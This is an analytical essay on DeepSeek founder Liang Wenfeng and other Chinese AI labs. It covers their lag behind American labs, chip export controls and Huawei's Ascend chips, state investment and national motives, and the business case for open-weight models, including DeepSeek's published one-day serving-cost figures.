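Liang gave several estimates of how far behind DeepSeek is. In the Chinese text printed in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says in quick succession that it is 12 months behind, 12 to 18 months, and 6 to 12 months. He then sums up by saying it is two years behind, with one-twentieth of the compute. Journalists reported different ranges from these remarks. Zhang gave 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave 6 to 18.

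The speech-recognition software may be partly to blame, although *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. Liang may also just have been thinking aloud. A lab can be six months behind at coding and two years behind in the size of model it can afford, so no single number would be quite right.

He wants to cut the lag to six months or even three, and perhaps overtake the Americans in some respects, while using "a fraction" of their compute. The Chinese phrase (几分之一) normally means between a half and a tenth, which is more than one-twentieth, so he expects to catch up partly by having more chips.

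Liang isn't trying to match the largest American models yet. His figure for their size, 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses on each token), is presumably a guess, since American labs rarely publish such details. He said that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan of its new funding.

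Another part of the gap is high-quality labelled data. Liang said foreign labs had started on it earlier, while Chinese labs had been working on it seriously for only about half a year (Momentum Works, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, 2026). He expected the Chinese labs to have the problem largely under control within a year.

Liang is willing to be behind for now, but he objects to imitating. A lab can be a year behind and still invent its own methods, as DeepSeek did with MLA, while a lab that copies quickly might be only three months behind without having invented anything.

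### The case for fast following

Fast following has worked well in China. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025, describes an industry used to taking foreign inventions, from smartphone apps to electric vehicles, and scaling them up faster than the countries that invented them. Following is also cheap, because the leader pays for the failed experiments and the follower already knows which idea worked. It is cheaper still for a lab that trains on the outputs of a stronger model, as American companies accuse some Chinese labs of doing.

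DeepSeek has benefited from following too. OpenAI previewed o1, the model that made chain-of-thought reasoning famous, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. OpenAI hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek's researchers had to work out much of it themselves. But they already knew that such a model was possible, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

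When Yu Lili raised the venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu's case for putting the market first, Liang said that Zhu's position was consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He pointed out that America's most profitable companies had built deep technical foundations before their breakthroughs. He also argued that copying a technology takes time and money even when it has no secrets. Anyone could in theory make Nvidia's chips, but a new team would have to catch up with a generation that Nvidia was already replacing.

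These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that following fails. Many companies have become rich by following, including some of the American ones on Liang's side of the argument. Liang also said that OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up, even by keeping its models closed. If he is right, followers do catch up, and they may not need to invent much.

Electric vehicles support Liang's argument better than his critics'. Chinese carmakers spent decades following foreign companies in petrol engines and never took the lead. They got ahead when the industry moved to batteries, where foreign companies had much less of a head start and Chinese companies did a lot of original work. If AI follows the same pattern, China's best chance is to get to the next method early.

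Following may also be less profitable in AI than in phones or cars. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, gave the example of an engineer with ten tasks to do in a day. A strong model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one five or six. The engineer can't tell in advance which ones the weaker model will get wrong, so he has to keep checking its work. Yao said this is why many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $50 or $20. He also said most consumers barely notice the difference, so a follower could still do well with a chatbot.

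So the disagreement is largely about how much models can still improve. If they soon stop getting better, followers will catch up and the cheapest producer will win. Liang sees no limit, in which case followers stay behind for as long as the leaders keep improving. Even so, he told investors in 2026 that he expected the lasting differences between models to be cost, time and user experience, in that order, with China producing the most AI at the lowest price. ChinaTalk calls this role a "token factory". It sounds a lot like the division of labour he had complained about two years earlier, except that DeepSeek's low costs come largely from methods it developed itself.

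### Can a Chinese company lead?

At AGI-Next, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang of Qwen called it a dangerous question and answered 20%, which he thought was already very optimistic. His main reason was that American labs put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while Qwen has little left over for it.

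Lin saw an advantage in being poor, because a lab with few chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems to fit each other. But he also remembered missing a chance to do this. A new chip takes about three years to develop, so in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, in three years. He told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In 2026 he was still there and models were still Transformers, and he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder.

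Yao was more hopeful and put the chances at "quite high", but only because he thinks fast following works. He said China copies quickly and then often does better, as it has in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

His doubts were close to Liang's. He said that researchers in China still prefer safer problems. Once someone has shown that something can be done, as with pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months. They are much less keen to work on continual learning or long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a method exists. He thought this was partly because Chinese labs had started on these things in 2023, a year after OpenAI. When asked which company was most likely to produce the next big change in method by 2027, he chose OpenAI.

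DeepSeek is partly an exception. Yao praised it for caring less than others about benchmark scores and more about the right thing to do. The next step on Liang's roadmap is continual learning, the kind of problem Yao said people avoid, and there is nobody for DeepSeek to follow on it.

Tang Jie of Zhipu was the bluntest about the present. He warned of a widening gap, reasoning that because most American models are closed, people excited by China's open ones might wrongly think China had overtaken America. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has a milder version of the warning, in which the gap "may not have narrowed". He is right that a ranking of open models leaves out most of the competition. Tang gave no probability. He put his hopes in younger researchers, who he said dare to take real risks, and in a better business environment that would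 give people like Lin more time to innovate.

### DeepSeek's effect on Zhipu

DeepSeek's rise made Zhipu realize it needed to change. Tang told the panel that Zhipu had hurried to put a chatbot online in 2023. When it launched, around August or September, about a dozen large models were already on the Chinese market, and none attracted as many users as their makers had hoped. He concluded that chat by itself didn't solve real problems. Zhipu had also expected chat to replace search, but Google had reinvented itself.

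After DeepSeek arrived, Tang decided the contest over chatbots was finished. Zhipu's leaders argued intensely in early 2025 about what to do next and then put everything into coding, which Tang thinks was the right decision.

This supports part of Liang's argument. A Chinese company's original work forced a Chinese rival to stop doing what everyone else was doing. But the field Zhipu chose was already proven. Anthropic had shown that programmers would pay for a good coding model, and Li Guangmi told the panel that Anthropic had been a great inspiration in China. Tang now wants to go further. He was sure that somebody would find a new paradigm in 2026 and hoped it would be Zhipu, but admitted it might not be.

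### The gap in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are still American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months, which is closer to the low end of Liang's range of six months to two years. But the leading American labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between the labs may well be wider than the gap between their products.

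## How much of the case is made in the name of the nation?

Chinese founders appeal to the nation less than outsiders often assume, and much of what sounds patriotic in their statements is about chips. It helps to separate three claims. The duty claim is that people who can build advanced AI owe it to China to do so. The community claim is that Chinese chipmakers and software companies will stay behind unless someone in China works at the frontier and shares what they learn. The dependence claim is only that a lab must train on the chips it can buy, and that the US government restricts sales of the best ones.

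A founder could accept any of these claims without the others. A founder with no feeling for China would still complain about export controls if they kept him short of chips. Liang Wenfeng makes the community and dependence claims at length and mentions duty only briefly. Tang Jie of Zhipu is the most open about duty. Lin Junyang's remarks about Qwen's shortage of compute are about dependence. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax say comparatively little about the nation.

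### Liang's complaint about chip bans

A Chinese lab's supply of Nvidia chips depends on both the US and Chinese governments. The US first restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the US restricted those too. In January 2026 the US began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

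High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s before the chip bans. In July 2024, Liang said that the bans were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he was answering a question from Yu Lili about fundraising. He was explaining why he didn't need investors, who could offer him money but probably not chips. He didn't say that the bans were unjust or that China had to defeat them.

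Liang still had the problem once he had the money. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, the fullest Chinese text of the unconfirmed 2026 transcript, he says he would ideally turn the whole funding round into chips within half a year, but he doubts this is possible. He says DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done superbly if it spent even 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan that year.

In 2024, Liang came closest to appealing to duty when he said that China should contribute and stop freeriding. But he thought China had been freeriding on technical communities led by the West, so he was describing an obligation to other countries, which is at most an unusual kind of patriotism.

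Liang did hope that Chinese society would come to value difficult research. He grew up in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught in a primary school. In the 1990s there was so much money to be made in the province that parents would come to the house and say studying was useless. He said they had all since changed their minds, and he expected Chinese society to come round to difficult research in the same way, once it had seen some people become rich and famous by doing it. "We just need some examples," he told Yu, and DeepSeek would presumably be one. He also thought that even if the world's top 50 AI experts weren't in China, DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

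Liang doesn't seem to think that researchers owe it to China to stay. He told the investors in 2026 that slightly more than half of the cleverest people go abroad and the rest stay, and that who does which is fairly random. If he saw AI as a national duty, he might have spoken more harshly of those who left.

### What Huawei learned from DeepSeek

Liang's claim that Chinese chipmakers struggle because they get their information second-hand has some support from Huawei, the largest of them. Huawei says customers raised many problems and requests about its Ascend AI chips after DeepSeek released its models openly. The company discussed these at length before presenting its response at a summit in Beijing in August 2025, which included opening up the software that programmers use to run models on the chips.

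This is roughly how Liang said a technical community should work. A lab at the frontier published a model that many companies wanted to run, their engineers tried it on Chinese chips, and the chipmaker found out what was wrong. Huawei would probably have learned much of this eventually from customers running Llama or Qwen, but a chipmaker is more likely to pay attention when companies across the country are trying to install the same model at once.

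By 2026 Liang was more interested in software than in information. Nvidia's chips have been hard to replace partly because of CUDA, the software platform that programmers have used for years to write code for them. A company that bought Chinese chips often couldn't get much out of them, because the code it needed didn't exist. Liang gave the investors three reasons to expect this advantage to disappear:

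- AI can now write code, so it can help to rebuild for Chinese chips what programmers built for Nvidia's.
- New high-level languages make the rebuilding quicker. A programmer writes an operation once, in fewer lines, and a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular machine) adapts it to the chip.
- CUDA grew out of chips for video games and has stayed compatible with them. Now that AI chips are the larger market, chipmakers have little reason to keep the two together, and a chip built only for AI doesn't need CUDA.

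Liang is referring to the language TileLang. Researchers at Peking University led its development, although he seems to credit DeepSeek with it in the transcript. He said DeepSeek had already trained a model on Nvidia's chips with almost none of Nvidia's software, and that it now had to do the same on Huawei's. (The model is named as V3 in the transcript, but he probably meant a later one, since V3 relied heavily on low-level Nvidia code.) He estimated the loss at 1–2% of the chip's efficiency, which he thought acceptable. The work wasn't finished, but he saw no obstacle to it.

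Liang also thought that export controls had helped Huawei. He said it would be hard for Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but since nobody can buy enough from Nvidia, everyone has to make the Chinese chips work. If he is right, the controls have given Huawei a community of users that it could hardly have built by itself.

### The "historic mission"

In this discussion, Liang used the phrase that sounds most like a national cause. He said there might be "a historic mission" in completely reversing the belief that Chinese chips have poor software. He expected this to happen within a year, leaving only the problem of how many chips Huawei could make.

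ChinaTalk's essay on the leaked minutes takes the phrase as a sign that Liang has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role". That may be right, since officials use the same phrase in speeches about the country's rejuvenation. But Liang described a narrow mission, to prove that a compiler works, and didn't say that DeepSeek exists to make China independent of Nvidia.

His purchases also suggest that independence is some way off. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, while the big internet companies were getting well over 100,000. He counted four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's, which made the allocation equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. That was enough to train a model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next. He said the machines due over the following months were "basically all" Nvidia.

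He admitted that 16,000 chips didn't mean very much to DeepSeek, and that the main purpose of buying them was to help Huawei get its software right. This is the best evidence in the transcript for a national motive, because it involves spending money. But a purely selfish company might do the same. If Washington cut off Nvidia's chips altogether, a lab that had already moved its code to Huawei's would be much better off than one that hadn't, and it makes sense to start preparing for that with a small number of chips.

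The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* makes Liang sound more committed to domestic chips than the transcript does. Two people told its reporters that Liang had called training on more domestic chips a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. The accounts are compatible if the article reports what DeepSeek wants in the long run and the transcript records what it could get that summer.

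### Are Huawei's chips as good as Liang says?

Liang's formula for the hardware gap, "four times plus two years", seems to mix two Nvidia systems, because he measured performance against the GB300 but counted the delay from the older GB200.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Each chip in a GB300 system is somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100 on comparable calculations, so Liang's ratio of four to one is about right, or slightly understates Nvidia's lead.

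Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the timing. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and the performance gap between individual chips to grow to about 17.5 times within a year. They disagree partly because Liang was asking when a large group of Huawei chips could do the same job as a group of Nvidia's, while Epoch AI was comparing individual chips. A buyer with enough space and electricity can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them.

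That works only if more chips are available. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, more than twelve times his allocation. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in the year, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Liang also expected production to hold China back for about three years. He said supply might no longer be the bottleneck in five years. China could reach that point without catching up with Nvidia.

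Price worried Liang much less. He told the investors that it wouldn't matter if a Huawei system cost twice or even three times as much as an Nvidia one that did the same work. His own figures show a commercial basis for this, so it needn't be put down to patriotism. At DeepSeek's API prices, a server pays for itself in about ten months, and at three times the price it would take about thirty. He expects Huawei's chips to be worth running for at most three years, against five for Nvidia's, so even at three times the price a Huawei system would just about pay for itself, ignoring its larger electricity bill.

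One of the investors did put the question in patriotic terms. He said he believed the Chinese were bound to succeed at hardware eventually, and asked whether the chips companies were buying would be obsolete in two or three years. Liang ignored the remark about the Chinese and told him how fast each company's chips depreciate. He also doesn't want DeepSeek to become self-sufficient. When asked about designing his own chips, he said a company that runs power stations doesn't have to build generators if it can buy them at a reasonable price.

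### The state as an investor

Liang's most quoted remark about the state is that "the government won't give me a single cent", as The Low Down translated it. In the transcript, he is contrasting DeepSeek with Bell Labs, which he said had no need to make money. ChinaTalk instead presents the remark as being about what would happen if DeepSeek failed.

The remark was badly timed, because two days later TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the "Big Fund", through which the Chinese state invests in semiconductors, was expected to be a lead participant in the round. In the end a different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invested 1 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), and Tencent invested ten times as much.

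The state fund's share of the round was no more than 2%. Sinocism's translated article puts DeepSeek's value before the investment at about 367.5 billion yuan, so the fund's 1 billion yuan bought roughly a quarter of 1% of the company, assuming it paid the same price as other investors. The money was also an investment, which the fund will want back. So Liang's remark was true in the sense that mattered to his listeners, that DeepSeek couldn't live on subsidies.

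A stake that small gives the state almost no power as a shareholder. But the Chinese government can influence a company without owning shares, because it can decide whether the company may go public, whether its staff may travel and which chips it may import. The investment probably matters more as a sign of approval to DeepSeek's other investors and to officials who might otherwise obstruct it.

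Liang had received a more public sign of approval the year before. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he attended a meeting in Beijing at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on the government's draft annual report. A month later he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. These invitations show that the leadership had noticed DeepSeek and wanted to be seen with its founder, but they are little evidence of why he started the company in 2023, when hardly anyone in the government can have heard of it.

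### Zhipu and sovereign AI

Tang talks about the nation more directly. He has spoken of contributing to it, and he traces Zhipu's "sovereign AI" project in Malaysia to a symposium with Xi. Sovereign AI is AI that a country runs on its own infrastructure and under its own laws, so that no foreign company or government can switch it off.

Buying sovereignty from abroad is slightly odd. If Malaysia replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, it still depends on a foreign company for the next model and for help when something breaks. It may be better off even so, because it can bargain with both. Tang describes the arrangement as a contribution to China, but for Malaysia it is a way to avoid relying too much on anyone. Those aims will be compatible only as long as Zhipu is the less demanding supplier.

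Zhipu also has more reason than most to see its fortunes as tied to China's. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. The department said they were helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. A year later it announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's chips. GLM-Image is much smaller than the company's flagship language models, so this did not prove that Zhipu could do without Nvidia.

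In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng complains less about chips than Liang does. He says that the main obstacle to progress keeps changing between algorithms, data and compute, and that compute has become easier to get because Nvidia keeps producing more. He doesn't mention export controls in that answer, perhaps because he didn't want to remind investors of the Entity List, or perhaps because he was only describing the industry as a whole. Either way, it is hard to read his answer as a call for the country to resist a blockade.

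Zhang does talk about China as a country with its own approach. When his interviewer asked what China and the US were competing over, he said it was a contest between two paths, or philosophies, of AI development. In his account, American companies concentrate capital on a few leading players and push for the most advanced technology they can reach. China can't easily concentrate resources like that, so it makes each stage of progress useful to industry before going on to the next. He described this as laying eggs along the way. He added that policymakers often talk about "AI plus all industries", a slogan of the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

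All this fits official policy well, and it also describes what Zhipu sells. Zhang thinks the US will probably go on taking technology from zero to one while China takes it from one to a hundred, at least for quite a long time. But in 2024 Liang had rejected this division of labour as a habit that China should give up. Both positions are respectable in Beijing, where the government wants both AI in every factory and original research. A founder who repeats official language therefore still has considerable choice about which part to repeat.

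### Moonshot and MiniMax

Yang and Yan have said less about the nation. Yang's argument for AGI is about the upper limit of human civilisation, and his mountain metaphor isn't tied to any particular country. MiniMax's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone", and Yan explained his reasons on an English-language podcast whose audience would have little reason to care whether China wins.

Their customers may explain some of this. When MiniMax applied to list in Hong Kong, it earned most of its revenue outside mainland China, largely from users of companion and video apps, whereas Zhipu has concentrated on state customers. Talk of national duty might help a company win a contract with a provincial government in China, but it wouldn't sell many companion apps in America and might encourage politicians there to ban them. This pattern could easily be a coincidence, since there are only a handful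 of companies to compare. DeepSeek also fits it poorly, because Liang began talking about China's place in technology before he had many customers.

### What founders can safely say

Chinese founders who speak in public will remember what happened to Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant, from going public in what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history. The following year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Ma largely disappeared from public life for some time.

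No founder says that he doesn't mind whether China or America gets to AGI first, or that Beijing should stop discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. This is weak evidence of what founders believe, because any who held these views would have good reason to keep quiet. Praise for national goals is also weak evidence, because a founder risks nothing by offering it and may please people who can help him.

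Statements that a founder would rather officials didn't hear are more informative, and Liang made several at the leaked meeting. He said that nearly all his new machines would come from Nvidia, that China was up to two years behind and that it wouldn't surpass America across the board while it had so much less compute. Chinese media picked out the remarks about relying on Nvidia and China's lag, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. These were awkward things for a national champion to say, though Liang's frustration over the coverage may have been mainly about the breach of confidence.

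The meeting wasn't entirely private, though. A state fund was about to invest, so someone from the government side may well have been listening, and Liang could have chosen phrases like "historic mission" for that person. ChinaTalk similarly thinks he sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological sovereignty but doesn't want to be "an out-and-proud part of China, Inc."

Liang's early statements and his later spending both suggest that his concern for Chinese technology is sincere. He was already saying in 2024 that China should contribute original work, before R1 made him famous and before any premier had invited him to a meeting. He then spent money and engineers' time on Huawei's software, when he could probably have left the job to the internet companies, which he said needed the chips more. Founders can also be both patriotic and prudent, and a patriotic founder who wants his company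 to survive will say much the same things about Huawei as one who cares only about survival.

But even if every patriotic phrase is sincere, the nation doesn't seem to be Liang's main reason. When he told the investors in 2026 why he and his colleagues had started DeepSeek, he spoke of great goodwill towards "this world". He predicted that OpenAI would face a challenge from China because Chinese companies would accept a smaller profit. His appeal in China also seems to have come from his modesty about money. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that the transcript went viral on mainland social media and credits this to a culture that values humility, discipline and long-term ambition.

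## Why do they release their models' weights?

In 2024 Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's open models mainly as a matter of culture. By 2026 he, Yang Zhilin and Yan Junjie were also arguing that open models are good business, and Liang thought giving things up made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. The business arguments need more checking, because a lab that publishes an expensive model's weights lets its rivals sell that model. Several large Chinese companies have kept their best models closed, at least for a time.

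### Respect and recruitment

In the 2024 interview, Yu Lili asked Liang how DeepSeek could defend its position if it gave away innovations such as MLA. Liang said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing models and papers. He said that researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that a company that contributes earns respect. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", in ChinaTalk's translation.

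This reason is partly commercial too, because respect helps a company hire. DeepSeek hires mostly from universities, where people make their names by publishing. A researcher at a closed lab may do equally good work without getting public credit for it. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet*, written by an investor in Moonshot, says that Moonshot opens its original work to earn trust, attract talent and get independent validation that no marketing budget could buy. An investor would want openness to be profitable, but the claim about talent is plausible.

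Respect doesn't seem to have been enough to keep people, though, and publishing also helps rival companies identify whom to hire. Liang told his investors in 2026 that a stable team was DeepSeek's only core interest and that losing it was the biggest risk. He said the funding round had substantially reduced that risk because employees got a lot of stock options. The remark is in Wu's annotated English version of the leaked transcript, *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*.

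Liang's claim that a lab loses nothing by being open is too strong. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to that of DeepSeek V3, including MLA. A year later investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, close to the roughly $52 billion valuation from DeepSeek's first funding round, according to Reuters. Moonshot would probably have found another good design by itself, but DeepSeek must have saved it a lot of time. Liang doesn't seem to mind. He told the investors that DeepSeek was happy to help even its competitors do better, and named Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

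### The claim that a closed lead is temporary

Liang next argued that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only temporarily. If rivals will catch up anyway, a lab gives up little by publishing. DeepSeek's R1, released four months after OpenAI previewed o1, is a good example of how quickly rivals can catch up.

But Liang's own argument against following implies that a series of temporary leads can add up to a permanent one. A company that releases a better closed model whenever rivals match its last one can always charge extra for the best model. So Liang's argument for releasing weights shows only that a lab can't live forever on one closed model, not that it gains nothing by keeping all its models closed.

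The argument is stronger for a lab that isn't ahead. American companies were already selling better models when DeepSeek released V2, so DeepSeek gave up little exclusivity outside China by publishing the weights.

Yu also pointed out that OpenAI and the French lab Mistral had both started as open source and then moved to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang said. He thought a strong technical ecosystem had to come first.

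### What outsiders do for an open model

Liang used "ecosystem" to mean other companies using DeepSeek's technology directly. He wanted DeepSeek to supply the foundation while others built products for businesses and consumers. If they did, DeepSeek wouldn't need to develop applications itself. A company can build on a closed model too, but its supplier may raise the price, withdraw the model or start selling a competing product. Nobody can easily take back weights a customer has downloaded, which also matters when governments restrict models.

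Outsiders also improve an open model at their own expense. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured how well different chips ran DeepSeek V4 after its release. AMD's chips did badly in the first few days. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made them run the model more than 100 times as fast. They needed the model's weights to do this, so they couldn't have done it for a model available only through an API.

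Yang sees the same advantage for Moonshot. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026, he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a standard, and that hardware makers often had to use them to prove that their products had improved (summarised in GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026)). A chipmaker that tunes its products for Kimi makes Kimi cheaper to run. But everyone who runs the model gets the saving, including companies that compete with Moonshot to sell it.

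DeepSeek has also released much of its working software. In the last week of February 2025, it published code every day for five days, including attention software for Nvidia's chips and the file system that stores its training data. Its explanation was much like Liang's, describing the releases as developers sharing "small-but-sincere progress".

### Lin's small models

Lin Junyang told the AGI-Next summit that people often asked him why Qwen published its models, and that a lot of it had come about by chance. One example is the 1.8-billion-parameter model, which Qwen built only because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. A junior colleague wanted students to have it so that they could graduate on time, and because the model already existed, releasing it took almost no extra work.

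Phone makers then told the team that 7 billion parameters were too many for their devices and 1.8 billion too few. They asked for a model with 3 or 4 billion, which Lin said was easy to make. So the release meant for students also helped Alibaba learn what manufacturers wanted.

Lin's reason is probably the most persuasive one for releasing small models, but it is much less persuasive for large ones. A student can't run a model with a trillion parameters on a laptop, or on most university computers. The student might still benefit if several companies host the model and compete on price, but a cheap closed model would help nearly as much.

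The price war of 2024 shows that closed models can be cheap too. DeepSeek offered V2 for 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Liang said he had cut prices partly because AI should be affordable to everyone. ByteDance soon lowered the price of its closed flagship to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

### How a lab earns money from a free model

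A downloaded model is a very large file. To use it, a company needs suitable chips, software to run the model on them and engineers to keep it working. Fortune (2026) noted in a report on Kimi K3 that companies that choose open models often need more technical expertise and have to rent chips from a cloud provider. Many would rather pay the developer for each request and let it run the model.

DeepSeek has released its models under the MIT licence since R1. Anyone can use them commercially for free, so DeepSeek earns nothing when a bank or a ministry runs one on its own machines. ChinaTalk concludes that the business customers who bring in most of DeepSeek's revenue must be paying for the API. Liang showed little interest in consumers. He told the investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 but kept them because their users were loyal.

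Other labs have found additional sources of income. Moonshot sells subscriptions as well as API access, and its licence for Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model, which gives Moonshot free advertising in the most successful products. Before it went public, Zhipu earned most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, a kind of use that earns DeepSeek nothing.

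A lab that publishes its weights has to compete with other companies that run the same model and sell access to it. Liang told the investors that this competition had no effect on DeepSeek's revenue, because others found its models hard to use and even harder to run cheaply.

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a post from the end of the same week of releases in 2025, helps to explain why. Each layer of V3 and R1 contains 256 "experts", small networks that each handle part of the work, and a token passes through only eight of them. A chip wastes much of its capacity if few tokens reach the experts it holds. DeepSeek therefore processed requests from many users together when it generated text. It spread the experts in each layer over 144 chips, with two on each chip and spare copies of some. A company with a few hundred employees couldn't produce enough requests to make this setup worthwhile.

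A large cloud company could run the models itself, and DeepSeek had just explained how. AMD's progress with V4 also suggests that well-funded engineers can solve many of the problems in weeks rather than years. Liang is probably right that most customers won't run the models themselves, but hosts selling the same model have very likely taken some business from DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

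DeepSeek also published figures for its own service in the post. They cover every request to V3 and R1 from the website, the app and the API in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every request.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already stored from earlier requests | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
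| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |

The last column adds up to $562,100. DeepSeek's own total, from unrounded numbers, was $562,027. About two-thirds of the money comes from output, although DeepSeek processed more than three times as much input as output.

For the cost, DeepSeek assumed that it rented Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each:

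226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The theoretical profit was therefore $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Companies usually state margin as a share of revenue, which would give a less impressive-sounding figure of about 85% for the same profit.

DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. At V3's prices, which were then about half of R1's, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, more than three times the cost of the chips. The free users matter more than the lower prices, and DeepSeek didn't say how many of the tokens anyone had paid for. But it needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the chips, so the service may well have paid for itself.

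But a company has many costs besides running its models. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek counted only the cost of serving users for a day. The calculation leaves out the researchers' salaries, the data, the training of V3 and R1, and the failed experiments. A host that downloads the weights avoids these costs, but DeepSeek has to find the money for them.

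DeepSeek also counted only the chips that were serving users at each moment. It used 278 machines at its peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. A host with no other work for its chips would pay for all 278 machines all day, which would cost $106,752 and reduce the margin to 426%. So a lab that does its own research has a small advantage over a company that only runs other people's models.

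Some later accounts have treated the theoretical revenue as real. ChinaTalk's essay on the leaked minutes, for example, states that R1's API earned DeepSeek $562,027 on an average day. The figure covers one particular day and includes V3 and the free services, and DeepSeek didn't receive most of the money.

### What Liang calls a reasonable profit

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek neither subsidised its prices nor made exorbitant profits, and that V2's price left only a small margin above cost. The later theoretical margin of 545% is much larger. DeepSeek may have become much better at running its models by then, and it charged more for R1 than for V3, though the two are the same size.

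In 2026 Liang described earning back the cost of a server in ten months as a reasonable profit. At constant prices, a server that ran for five years would bring in six times its cost, before paying for electricity and staff. AI prices fall quickly, so the true figure would be lower, but this is still a good business.

He also said that DeepSeek could have charged more, since customers would use almost as many tokens if it doubled its prices. He had once feared too much demand for a new model, so he set a high price, and this made the team unhappy. When he later cut the price to a quarter of that, everyone was happy.

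It's hard to know how much of this restraint is voluntary. Customers might use as many tokens at twice the price, but they could buy them from another host running the same weights, so a lab that publishes its models can't charge far more than the cheapest competent host. If Liang is right that others find the models very hard to run cheaply, he could raise prices a lot and has chosen not to. Otherwise, competition would have kept his prices low anyway.

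DeepSeek's total revenue is also unclear. Liang mentioned several hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026, but he introduced the number with "say", so it may have been only a rough figure. He thought the company might be close to a net profit the following year if demand grew.

### Openness and the odds of reaching AGI

By 2026 Liang was presenting openness as part of a wider argument about restraint. He told the investors that AGI would be so valuable that nobody needed to worry yet about how to divide the proceeds. His priority was to raise DeepSeek's chance of success, and he believed that restraint helped. DeepSeek avoided side projects, didn't fight to keep the many users who arrived in early 2025, and tried not to become a rival to other companies.

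The sentence linking open source to restraint is garbled in both Wu's English version and 36Kr's. But Liang says soon after that open source, goodwill and helping others haven't made DeepSeek take less, and may even have helped.

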